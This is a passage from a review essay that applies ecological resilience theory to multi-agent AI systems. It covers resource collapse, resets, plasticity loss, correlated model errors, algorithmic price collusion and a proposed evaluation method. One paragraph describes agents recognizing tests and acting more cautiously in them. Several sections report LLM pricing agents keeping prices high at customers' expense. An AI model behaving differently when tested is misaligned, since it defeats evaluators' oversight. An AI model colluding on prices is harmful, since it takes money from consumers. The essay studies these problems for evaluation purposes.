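of its capacity. At *D*/*G* = 0.9, there is a stable level at 66 per cent and a threshold at 34 per cent. The two meet at 50 per cent when demand equals *G*, and beyond that there is no balance at all. A group that simply never cut back would show the same change at the same point.

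The agents contributed to the collapse by not adapting enough. They could have reduced their demand, and the plan calculated to be best for the group sustained the reserve even under scarcity. Selfish users who gave enough weight to their later service would also have preserved it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved like impatient planners. This failure of foresight under scarcity does not require a second pattern of behaviour.

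The comparison is also between runs with different regrowth rates, so it does not show whether a depleted group would recover if regrowth improved. In the simplified model, faster regrowth would not save a reserve that had already fallen below the new threshold unless the agents drew less. The reserve could therefore show hysteresis even if the agents' behavior never changed.

### Hundreds of agents with written strategies

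Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups as large as 256 by having the models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then turned them into programs. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The programs then played 20-round games, with access only to the number of players who had cooperated in earlier rounds.

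In their resource game, a cooperator takes half as much as a defector. If everyone cooperates, a full stock stays full. If everyone defects in a single round, the stock is gone forever, again because of the rules. Between these extremes, the stock has no threshold of its own. If a fixed share *c* of the players cooperates in every round, the stock settles at a fraction

(3 − 2/*c*)/*c*

of its maximum. That is 86 per cent of a full stock when 90 per cent cooperate, 63 per cent when 80 per cent do and 20 per cent when 70 per cent do. At two-thirds or fewer, the stock dwindles to nothing. Any stock above zero returns to the same level for a given *c*, so a sudden lasting collapse in this game would have to come from a change in how many players cooperate.

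Written strategies could produce such a change. Suppose every program cooperates if at least half the players did so in the previous round. Full cooperation and full defection would then both persist, and a single bad round could move the group from cooperation to defection. The public goods game that Willis and colleagues also ran, in which players decide whether to pay into a common fund, is the best place to look for this. It has no stock to run out, so only the strategies could keep cooperation from returning. But the researchers varied the mixture of selfish and collective strategies, and a difference in results between two mixtures does not show that any one mixture has two regimes.

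They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, the population moved towards selfish strategies and poor results for everyone. Here the agents' behaviour changed, not just the resource, but the result suggests only one end state. If cooperation has no basin of attraction under these conditions, users would abandon the cooperative strategies again after an operator restored them.

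## Where the regime-shift picture fails for learned agents

An operator can return a group of agents to an exact earlier state, which nobody can do with a lake or a forest. The operator reloads saved weights, deletes notes and clears each agent's *context*, the text it is currently working from. Researchers do this routinely. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested how well a language model could still learn by copying it partway through training and training the copy on Vietnamese text. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original, which the test had not changed. If the whole history of a failure is stored in the agents, resetting them removes both that history and the hysteresis.

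### What a reset leaves behind

Much of the history is usually elsewhere. Suppose language-model agents irrigate twelve farms from a shared reservoir that holds 1,000 units of water. Each day 120 units flow in, the agents draw 100, and the other 20 spill over. Then a false note in the agents' shared memory warns of a drought, so they draw 200 units a day to soak the fields early. After ten days, 200 units remain. The agents have also failed to deliver water they promised to a neighbouring district, and some farmers have started operating their valves by hand.

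| Location of the history | What the failure left there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts and shared notes | The false warning | Deleting the note or restoring a saved copy |
| Weights, if the agents keep learning | A habit of drawing early | Reloading saved weights, which also discards anything useful learned since |
| The reservoir | 200 units instead of 1,000 | Time, or water from elsewhere |
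| The memory of the district's own agent | A record of broken promises | The district's decision to trade again |
| The farmers | Distrust | A period of reliable service |

The operator directly controls only the agents' notes and weights. Suppose the agents also draw 200 units a day whenever the reservoir is below 400, because each expects the others to drain it. Deleting the note then fails, because the fresh agents see a low reservoir, draw heavily and empty it in two and a half days. Refilling the reservoir without deleting the note also fails, because the reservoir is back to 200 units ten days later. The operator has to delete the note and either refill the reservoir or hold the agents to 100 units a day for ten days, until it reaches 400.

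A reset also leaves the basin of attraction unchanged, because the reloaded agents are the same ones that failed. Another false note would have the same effect.

Ecologists can reply that hysteresis in nature also often lies outside the organisms. Someone could have resown the lost grasses on Holling's overgrazed ranches, but the soil had changed. Resetting the agents is like resowing the grasses. The analogy therefore fails only where the operator can restore everything that matters, for example when a team of agents sorts files inside a closed test environment. In that case, the important measure is how long it takes to notice the failure and reload. In other systems, an evaluator has to check whether function returns after a reset and, if it doesn't, what outside the agents is preventing recovery.

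### Agents that keep learning

The surface under Holling's ball can change, usually through slow forces such as soil or climate. Learning agents change the surface by responding to it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe each learner's parameters as a dynamical system coupled to those of the other learners, because each agent learns from experience that the others' current policies help to produce. A deviation that one agent would once have corrected may now grow because its partner has since learned something.

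Regime-shift theory can still describe learned agents if the state includes every agent's parameters and the environment. The rules of motion then stay fixed, and so does the basin in this larger space. Only the slice of the basin that concerns a single agent moves. But an evaluator can explore very little of a space with millions of dimensions, so in practice a measured threshold applies to a group at the point in its training when the evaluator tested it.

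That point matters even for a single learner, because neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of image tasks, each with two kinds of object to tell apart. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they were at best slightly better than a simple linear model. The team also used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, its performance peaked at about 3 million steps and then collapsed, so a test at the peak would have missed the decline. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

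Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, ran what amounts to a hysteresis test on cooperative learners. They trained agents on a series of tasks with QMIX and a related method, QPLEX, then returned them to a task they had mastered earlier. Even with ample training time, the agents could not regain their earlier performance, and a new network trained from scratch did better. Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to neurons whose updates have become tiny relative to their weights, mostly in the part of the network that combines the agents' values into one for the team. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) offers a theory in which ordinary training permanently traps a network's parameters in this kind of state. That is close to a regime shift inside the network, except that the network loses its capacity to adapt and may still perform its current task.

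Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss by randomly resetting a tiny proportion of little-used units at each step of training. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for groups that learn one task after another, found a notably smaller loss over more than 10 billion steps, perhaps because its networks had separate outputs for each task.

The speed of change also matters. In four benchmarks, Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found much less loss of plasticity when tasks changed gradually. They argue that a small change moves a basin without destroying it, so the parameters stay inside. Ecologists, however, worry that slow change can go unnoticed until the basin disappears. Liu and Mou's proof does not rule this out, because each small change can shrink the radius within which the proof guarantees a return to 1 − ε times its previous value, where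 ε limits the size of the change. If ε is 0.01, applying this bound 100 times leaves a guarantee for only 37 per cent of the original radius.

Larger language models lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, and all of them eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The onset followed

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.827,

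where *P* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent vocabulary, and *T* is the number of training tasks, each of 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Doubling the size of a model thus delays the onset by about 77 per cent. A model with a billion parameters would reach it after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, although this extrapolates to three times the largest size they tested. The decline was small, and it also appeared when they mixed the languages together instead of switching between them.

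Frozen agents don't change their own part of the landscape, so a measured basin remains valid until the resource, the other agents or the model version changes. In this respect they fit Holling's picture better than a forest does. But Walker and colleagues' definition of resilience includes the capacity to reorganize, and a frozen policy with no memory can only use responses it already has. Language-model agents can reorganize to some extent by rewriting their notes or dividing the work differently.

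The analogy still holds, but because of these problems, an evaluator of learning agents has to repeat the test as training continues and check each time whether the agents can still learn.

### Copies that fail together

Species that fluctuate out of step can keep a community steady, because some do well while others do badly. *Portfolio Effects and Synchrony in Coral Communities* points to substantial evidence for this. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* uses the term *portfolio effect* for the tendency of stability to increase with the number of populations. Ten copies of one model provide the redundancy that Han and colleagues want AI to borrow from ecosystems, but they may all respond alike in every context.

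A formula shows how much this matters. If each of *N* agents makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average error has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*].

Adding agents shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Ross, So and colleagues call this a risk floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). They found a floor of about half the variance of a single model in trading decisions by seven different language models.

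By the same formula, *N* agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.70 among copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and about 0.40 between small models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

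| Correlation of errors | Independent agents that ten are worth | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (human forecasters) | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 (different small models) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 (copies of one small model) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.77 (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last figure probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because the same chance outcome affects every forecast of an event. If ten people each give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, their errors are identical although nobody has made a mistake. Begin and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. In their simulated prediction market, ten copies of an agent answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, no better than a single agent's 70.2 per cent.

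Buying models from different companies may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues also found that correlation rose with capability and that a shared provider made no significant difference, but their 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families may overstate diversity.

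Training may be part of the cause. *Preference optimization* makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers evaluators prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after this step and found that the correlation among copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion.

Programs written separately can fail together, whether people or AI agents write them. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers worked separately from the same specification, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents running on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures were independent.

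Diversity still helped. A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though the average would have been below one if the programs had failed independently. The benefit depended on which programs were in the trio. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, which is worse than the average single program.

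Studies disagree on whether mixing different models improves a team's performance. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), eight agents using a mixture of models beat the best single model by up to 14 percentage points on a logic benchmark. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates that mixing three model families raises the limit on a team's effective size from 1.18 to 1.86 agents on hard multiple-choice questions and from 1.74 to 2.85 on hard arithmetic. But in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams of ten small models did worse than the best uniform team in six of eight comparisons. One mixed team scored 34 per cent on arithmetic, while a team using only its stronger model scored 59 per cent.

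*When Agents Disagree* (2026) suggests how both results can be true. A mixed team produces more varied answers, which help if the step that selects among them is good enough and do harm if it is not. All these studies measure accuracy on questions, so they are only indirect evidence about how mixed teams cope with disturbances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a reason to expect mixing to help with disturbances too, since agents that run on the same model share blind spots and are less able to correct errors they receive from one another.

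Diversity is only one source of stability in ecosystems. *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability* simulated food webs and found that the steadiness of individual populations contributed nearly twice as much to the community's stability as differences in when the populations rose and fell. Very reliable agents might likewise make up for some missing diversity. Holling's argument for using several different controls suggests that designers can also add diversity outside the models.

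A uniform group can still have regimes, and its thresholds may even be sharper. Suppose each of ten agents stops limiting its harvest once the orchard falls below some level. If their levels are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 per cent of a full orchard, a fall to 39 per cent makes three of them stop limiting their harvests. If all ten share a level of 40 per cent, the same fall makes them all stop at once. The regime-shift picture therefore still applies without a portfolio effect, but the group loses a safeguard. An evaluator should measure how often agents fail together under the relevant disturbance, because the number of models is a poor guide to this.

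### Groups with no agreed state variable

The calculations for the apple tree started from one number, the count of apples on it. There is no agreed number for the state of a group of text-based agents. The model's weights stay the same. The agents' notes do change, but it is hard to say by how much. Adding the word "not" barely alters a note's wording but can reverse its effect, and a paraphrase may change every word without changing what the note does. Without a meaningful distance between states, an evaluator can't say how fast a deviation shrinks.

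Agents that learn often have far too many numerical parameters to examine. Rudd-Jones and colleagues compress these into fewer dimensions, which loses information, and they warn that their estimates may depend on how much of the early run they discard.

In practice, ecologists follow a summary of a lake's condition, such as the amount of algae, rather than tracking every organism. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the price is such a summary. The true value of an asset rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the traders' orders moved the price. If the average order is λ times the gap between value and price, and each unit of average order moves the price by δ, then a fraction 1 − δλ of the gap remains after each round, so the return rate per round is δλ. Traders running on Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a λ of about 1.51 and those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.15, so the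 Gemini traders closed gaps roughly 31 per cent faster.

An evaluator can sometimes do without a state variable by expressing the size of a disturbance as the number of apples removed or agents replaced, then recording whether function returned. Measuring basin stability requires only this information. The lack of a state variable is therefore a bigger obstacle to measuring return rates and early-warning signals than to measuring persistence of function.

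Short tasks are a more serious problem. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an episode lasts about 80 steps for robotic hands and about 1,600 for swarms of drones. If a deviation shrinks by 0.5 per cent per step, two-thirds of it remains after 80 steps. Systems with long transients, such as the Q-learners that cooperated for two million steps, would need far longer to settle.

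A team that books one flight and then stops never has a steady state, so the regime-shift picture fails, and the evaluator can record only whether the team finished, how well and how late. The picture may hold on a larger scale, just as a meadow can persist although its annual plants die every year. A service that books a thousand flights a day can have a normal success rate and a threshold below which it fails. But this requires something to carry over between tasks, such as notes, a budget or a queue of unfinished work, because otherwise one failure can't make the next more likely.

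### Agents that can foresee a threshold

Unlike an apple tree, a language-model agent can change its behaviour when an operator warns it that it is about to destroy a resource. In Borah's game, whatever the agents leave in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. A group that always takes $48 per round exhausts any pool below $96. Suppose a shock cuts the pool to $90 and an operator tells the agents about this threshold. If they take only $30 in the next round, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. If they take nothing, even a pool of $12, the smallest that can regrow, is full again after four rounds. Changing their behaviour near the threshold therefore lowers it from $96 to $12.

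However, foresight alone is not enough to prevent overuse. In the study of shared energy reserves, agents kept drawing too much under scarcity even though a sustainable plan existed. Foresight can also create a threshold, because an agent that expects the others to empty the pool gains nothing by leaving anything in it. A rumour of collapse can then cause a collapse, as in a bank run.

The warning may also be false. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value of the asset was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were language models, their agreement, which had stabilized the market when the information was good, destabilized it. The average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times its baseline. Only 42 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value,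 compared with all of them under neutral comments.

Ecologists who study managed systems know this problem, because fishers and farmers can also foresee a collapse. Walker and colleagues' framework includes people's ability to influence resilience, which they call *adaptability*. The analogy therefore still holds for agents with foresight, but a threshold depends on what they have been told, so the evaluator should test them with no warning, an accurate warning and a false warning.

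Test awareness is harder to deal with. Language models can sometimes recognize a test and may behave differently in one. Suppose a group recognizes 80 per cent of its tests, and in those it acts with restraint and always survives the shock. When it doesn't recognize the test, it survives 40 per cent of the time, as it would in real use. Its measured basin stability would be

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88,

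more than twice the true figure of 0.4. Additional runs would only make the wrong answer more precise. Recovery times could mislead in the same way if agents tried harder to recover during tests.

A group of learned agents still has a basin of attraction in real use, but a test that the group recognizes measures a different basin. Ecologists have a similar problem with wary animals, and they use hidden cameras to observe them undisturbed. An evaluator can likewise make tests harder to recognize and compare the results with real incidents.

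## When the behaviour that persists is harmful

Recovery time and the size of the largest tolerable disturbance measure how well a pattern of behaviour lasts, but not whether it is desirable. Pricing programs are the best-studied example of harmful behaviour that persists. Two of them can keep prices high at customers' expense and return to those prices after almost any shock.

### A cartel that repairs itself

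Sellers *collude* when they jointly keep prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learners would do this without being told to. Two simulated sellers each chose one of 15 prices every period. They knew nothing about demand, could not communicate and remembered only the last pair of prices, so the market had 225 possible states. Each unit cost 1 to make. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

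The sellers explored less and less over hundreds of thousands of periods, until their strategies stopped changing. Across 1,000 sessions, their average profit ended up 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other seller cut its price in response, and the first seller also priced low once it could follow its own strategy again. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The seller that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off more than 95 per cent of the time.

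This cartel is highly resilient when judged by recovery time. It also does well by the ecological standard, at least against disturbances to prices. In 92 per cent of sessions, the sellers returned to their long-run prices from each of the 225 states, which gives those sessions a basin stability of 1.

### Whether the sellers punish each other

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers defend by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Without punishment, high prices might only mean that the programs failed to learn how profitable a price cut would be. Calvano and colleagues argue that their programs had learned well. By their calculation, both programs were playing a best response to each other in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2 per cent. Programs without memory, which can't punish, made only modest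 extra profits. After a small forced price cut, both programs first lowered their prices further, which is hard to explain if the system was simply returning to its previous prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and switched learning off before testing them. They found the same pattern after a forced price cut. Prices returned in 98 per cent of pairs, after an average of 4.7 periods, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent.

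But the rival reacted in much the same way when a seller *raised* its price to the monopoly level, cutting its own price from about 1.78 to 1.51 although the increase had not harmed it. In 89 per cent of pairs, every state led back to the same long-run behaviour, so these pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance to prices. Even pairs with random strategies returned 70 per cent of the time, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained pairs.

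Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each seller's fixed strategy. On average, it earned 17.5 per cent more than continuing to collude. They think Calvano and colleagues missed this by checking only single departures from a strategy, not whole plans. In five pairs trained until their strategies stabilized, as in the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4 per cent. Cheating would have been more profitable, but the sellers had stopped exploring before they found a way to do it profitably. Goll and colleagues' Q-learners kept cooperating for two million steps for a similar reason.

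This is strong evidence that punishment does not fully explain the high prices. Prices do fall further after a small cut, but that need not be punishment, because a strategy with a separate entry for each of 225 states can bring prices back up by almost any path. In theory, high prices can persist with or without punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners hold high prices without any punishment and others under which they punish permanently. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that broad families of reasonable algorithms can produce high prices without threats.

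Both sides agree that the high prices are real and return after a cut, but they disagree about why. The cause affects what might end the cartel. If punishment sustained the cartel, a clever competitor would have no reason to break away, but if the sellers stopped exploring too soon, a competitor that kept looking for better plans could profit.

### Sellers that run on language models

Language models can reach high prices without this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods and told them to maximize long-run profit. They ran the experiment 21 times with a prompt that repeated the profit goal and 21 times with one that mentioned that lower prices usually increase the number of units sold. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts, but the first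 led to higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly.

Plans to avoid a price war were part of the cause. Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038.

They did not force a price cut and time the recovery, but their statistical analysis allows a rough estimate of its speed. With the first prompt, an agent's price depended on its own previous price with a weight of 0.484 and on its competitor's with a weight of 0.103. If both agents follow this rule, a dip in both prices shrinks to 59 per cent of its size each period. With the second prompt, the weights were 0.280 and 0.022, so the dip shrinks to 30 per cent. The agents given the second prompt, which charged lower prices,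 would therefore recover faster, so the return rate is a poor measure of harm.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive 1.47.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets with four sellers, using small, cheap models with little or no reasoning. The competitive price in these markets was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 periods. Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers earned 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano sellers earned less than competitive sellers would, but only because they charged so much (2.62 on average) that many customers bought nothing.

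After the first 30 periods, Claude sellers lowered their own price in response to only 18 per cent of new undercuts, and Gemini sellers in response to 22 per cent. High prices so persisted with little punishment, which fits Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's account better than the original account.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion either. Sellers earned only 2 per cent of the extra profit in markets with one of each model, but 92 per cent in markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers. Diversity may therefore strengthen a harmful regime in some markets.

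There is also evidence from real markets, although it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which Assad and colleagues found that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### Resilience of what, to what?

Anyone who calls a system resilient should answer the question in the title of a 2001 paper by the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues, "Resilience of What to What?" For the pricing cartel, the first "what" is high prices, and their resilience depends heavily on the second, the disturbance.

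| Disturbance | What happens to the cartel |
|---|---|
| One seller cuts its price for one period | Prices return, mostly within five to seven periods |
| Prices start at any other combination | They return from every combination in 92% of sessions |
| Each seller gets a new partner and keeps learning | The profit gain falls from 85% to about 20%, then recovers most of the loss |
| Each seller gets a new partner and cannot learn | The average price falls from 67% to 13% of the way from competitive to monopoly |

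The last row comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, and the others come from Calvano and colleagues. An evaluator would call the cartel almost indestructible after testing only price cuts, but fragile after testing only new partners. Sellers that kept learning, however, adapted to their new partners in less than a tenth of the time their original training had taken.

Ecologists face the same question because degraded ecosystems can be very resilient. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* describes coral reefs that algae have taken over. The algae occupy the space and trap sediment, so fewer young corals settle. As more reefs in a region change, fewer corals remain to supply new ones. Poverty can also sustain itself. Poor fishers may overfish, then turn to destructive methods such as dynamite when catches decline, which leaves them poorer still. Ecologists value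 persistence in a healthy reef, but in both of these cases it prevents recovery.

Someone who wants to end such a regime can use the same measurements to find the weakest disturbance that would end it. For example, the size of a committed minority that can overturn a naming convention also shows how many agents a reformer would need. The review suggests that early-warning signals could reveal when an unwanted regime is weak enough for an intervention to work. A regulator who forced the cartel to cut prices temporarily would achieve almost nothing, whereas separating the sellers would work at least until they learned to collude again. Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee reports that in another market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

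The review also warns that a change that benefits one group can harm another, so researchers who call a change positive should say for whom. Before measuring anything, an evaluator of AI agents therefore has to name whose welfare counts and which function should persist. The cartel's quick recovery is a success if that function is "stable profits for the sellers" but a failure if it is "affordable goods for customers".

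### Joint welfare and the people outside the group

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues try to avoid this problem by including joint welfare in their definition of cooperative resilience. This works when the agents are harmed by their own behaviour. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy experiment, for example, the households whose agents drained the shared reserve later had worse service, and a measure of the group's welfare would reflect that loss.

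Customers of a cartel are outside the group. Their loss can be calculated as *consumer surplus*, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. Lee gives the formula for this type of market. For two sellers that both charge a price *p* and 100 potential customers, it is

25 × ln(1 + 2e^(4(2 − *p*))).

| Price | Sellers' joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
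|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.78 (a common price among the Q-learners) | 64.6 | 44.0 | 108.6 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

At a price of 1.78, the sellers' joint welfare is 45 per cent higher than under competition, and their customers' surplus is 38 per cent lower. The cartel would count as a success under a definition that covers only the sellers.

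Defenders of the definition can reply that the evaluator should include customers in the group. That helps, but the evaluator still has two choices to make. One is how to combine the gains and losses. Most of what customers lose goes to the sellers, so the total falls by only 6 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at the total would overlook most of the harm to customers.

The evaluator must also choose what to compare the group with. The cooperative resilience score normally uses the group's own undisturbed behaviour, which here is the cartel. Suppose an evaluator scores sellers' profit and consumer surplus separately, combines them with the harmonic mean, and leaves out the time before the disturbance. If a disturbance ends the cartel for good and prices fall to the competitive level, profit scores 44.6/64.6 = 0.69 and surplus scores 71.5/44.0 = 1.63. The combined score is 0.97, so even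 with consumer surplus included, this outcome scores slightly lower than a cartel that quickly recovers, which scores about 1.

If the evaluator uses competitive prices as the reference instead, the ranking reverses. Competition scores 1 and the cartel 0.86.

The choice of reference matters even if we consider only the sellers' interests. In 4 of Lee's 20 runs with Gemini sellers, prices froze at their opening level of 3.00. This was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. Yet in their notes the sellers described a stable cooperative equilibrium that none of them had reason to leave. If their own poor performance were the reference, these sellers would look perfectly resilient, as idle agents would, even though they were harming their customers and themselves.

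Customers may also have their own agents, which makes it harder to decide who is in the group. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on markets where language models shop for people. Platforms and sellers in those markets independently learned complementary ways to exploit the shopping agents' biases, so consumers lost out even though the companies had no agreement. An evaluator who included every agent in such a market could still miss the harm by counting completed purchases, because a shopping agent that overpays has completed its task.

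## How to test a cooperative system for both properties

Once an evaluator has settled whose welfare counts, a single set of runs can measure both speed of recovery and persistence of function. The test has five steps:

1. Name the function and its lowest acceptable level.
2. List the disturbances that the system might face.
3. Apply each disturbance at several sizes, many times at each size, and also run the system undisturbed.
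4. In every run, record whether function returns to the acceptable level, how long that takes, and what state the system ends in.
5. Remove the disturbance and see whether the old regime comes back.

The undisturbed runs are necessary because some groups collapse on their own. The last step distinguishes a regime shift from an ordinary response to ongoing pressure.

### Two delivery teams, an invented example

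Suppose 20 language-model agents deliver parcels with 40 shared vans. They normally need about 24 vans at a time and deliver 500 parcels an hour. The evaluator decides that 400 parcels an hour is the lowest acceptable rate. The disturbance is a group of newcomers that each reserve one van and never use it.

Even with ten newcomers, 30 vans remain, more than the team needs, so any failure must come from how the agents react. Agents that find vans missing may start to reserve them early, which makes vans scarcer for the others, who then do the same. The agents' notes could preserve this habit after the newcomers leave.

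The newcomers stay for four hours. A team has recovered once it delivers at least 400 parcels an hour for 20 consecutive minutes, and its recovery time runs from the newcomers' arrival to the start of those 20 minutes. Two teams, Ash and Birch, each complete 50 runs at every size of disturbance. Neither team fails in 50 undisturbed runs.

| Newcomers | Ash: runs that recover | Ash: median time (minutes) | Birch: runs that recover | Birch: median time (minutes) |
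|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 of 50 | 6 | 50 of 50 | 19 |
| 4 | 50 of 50 | 9 | 50 of 50 | 23 |
| 6 | 41 of 50 | 16 | 49 of 50 | 31 |
| 8 | 12 of 50 | not reached | 46 of 50 | 44 |
| 10 | 0 of 50 | not reached | 31 of 50 | 118 |

The evaluator treats a run that has not recovered after four hours as right-censored at that point. The medians come from the Kaplan–Meier curve for all 50 runs, so there is no median unless at least half of them recover.

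With two or four newcomers, both teams always recover and Ash is much faster. With six, Ash still has the shorter median recovery time, but it fails to recover nine times and Birch fails once. If the teams were equally likely to recover, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. With eight or ten newcomers, Birch is better on both measures. If the evaluator requires recovery in at least 90 per cent of runs, Ash can handle up to four newcomers and Birch can handle up to eight.

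Reporting only the median time of completed recoveries would hide this reversal. With eight newcomers, that median might be 15 minutes for Ash and 41 for Birch, even though Ash fails in three-quarters of its runs.

The ranking can also depend on the deadline. Suppose that, with six newcomers, 38 Ash runs and 24 Birch runs have recovered after half an hour, 41 and 43 after an hour, and 41 and 49 after four hours. An operator who has to restore service within half an hour should prefer Ash, while one who can wait an hour or more should prefer Birch. The evaluator should publish the whole curves, because a median can't show that they cross.

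### Removing the disturbance

After four hours, the evaluator removes the newcomers, frees their vans and watches for another four hours. With ten newcomers, all 50 Ash runs had failed, and suppose that 46 of them stay below 400 parcels an hour. The agents in those runs still reserve vans early although all 40 are available again, which is strong evidence of a regime shift. Birch had failed in 19 runs, but 17 of those recover once the newcomers have gone. Most of Birch's failures were therefore responses to continuing pressure. (Some of the 46 Ash runs might recover after a day, so the evaluator should report how long the watch lasted.)

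The end state also matters in runs that count as successes. Suppose that in 12 of Birch's 31 recoveries with ten newcomers, the agents have stopped sharing and each keeps one van for itself. They deliver 420 parcels an hour, which is enough to count as recovery even though the system is now in a different regime. With a minimum of 450, these runs would count as failures, and Birch's recovery rate would fall from 62 per cent to at most 38 per cent.

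### How much fifty runs can prove

Neither team failed with four newcomers, but either might still fail occasionally. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 50 recoveries in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If a team completes 50 test runs with a newcomer and never fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 6 per cent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A team that failed 6 per cent of the time would fail about 12 times a year if four newcomers arrived every week. To bring the limit below 1 per cent, the evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure, and to bring it below 0.1 per cent, 2,995.

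Runs at neighbouring disturbance sizes can provide extra evidence. If four newcomers are at least as hard to cope with as two, the 100 runs across both sizes lower the limit for two newcomers to about 3 per cent. But larger disturbances are not always harder. The GPT-4 agents in the orchard scored best after the largest of three single shocks, although that may be due to chance.

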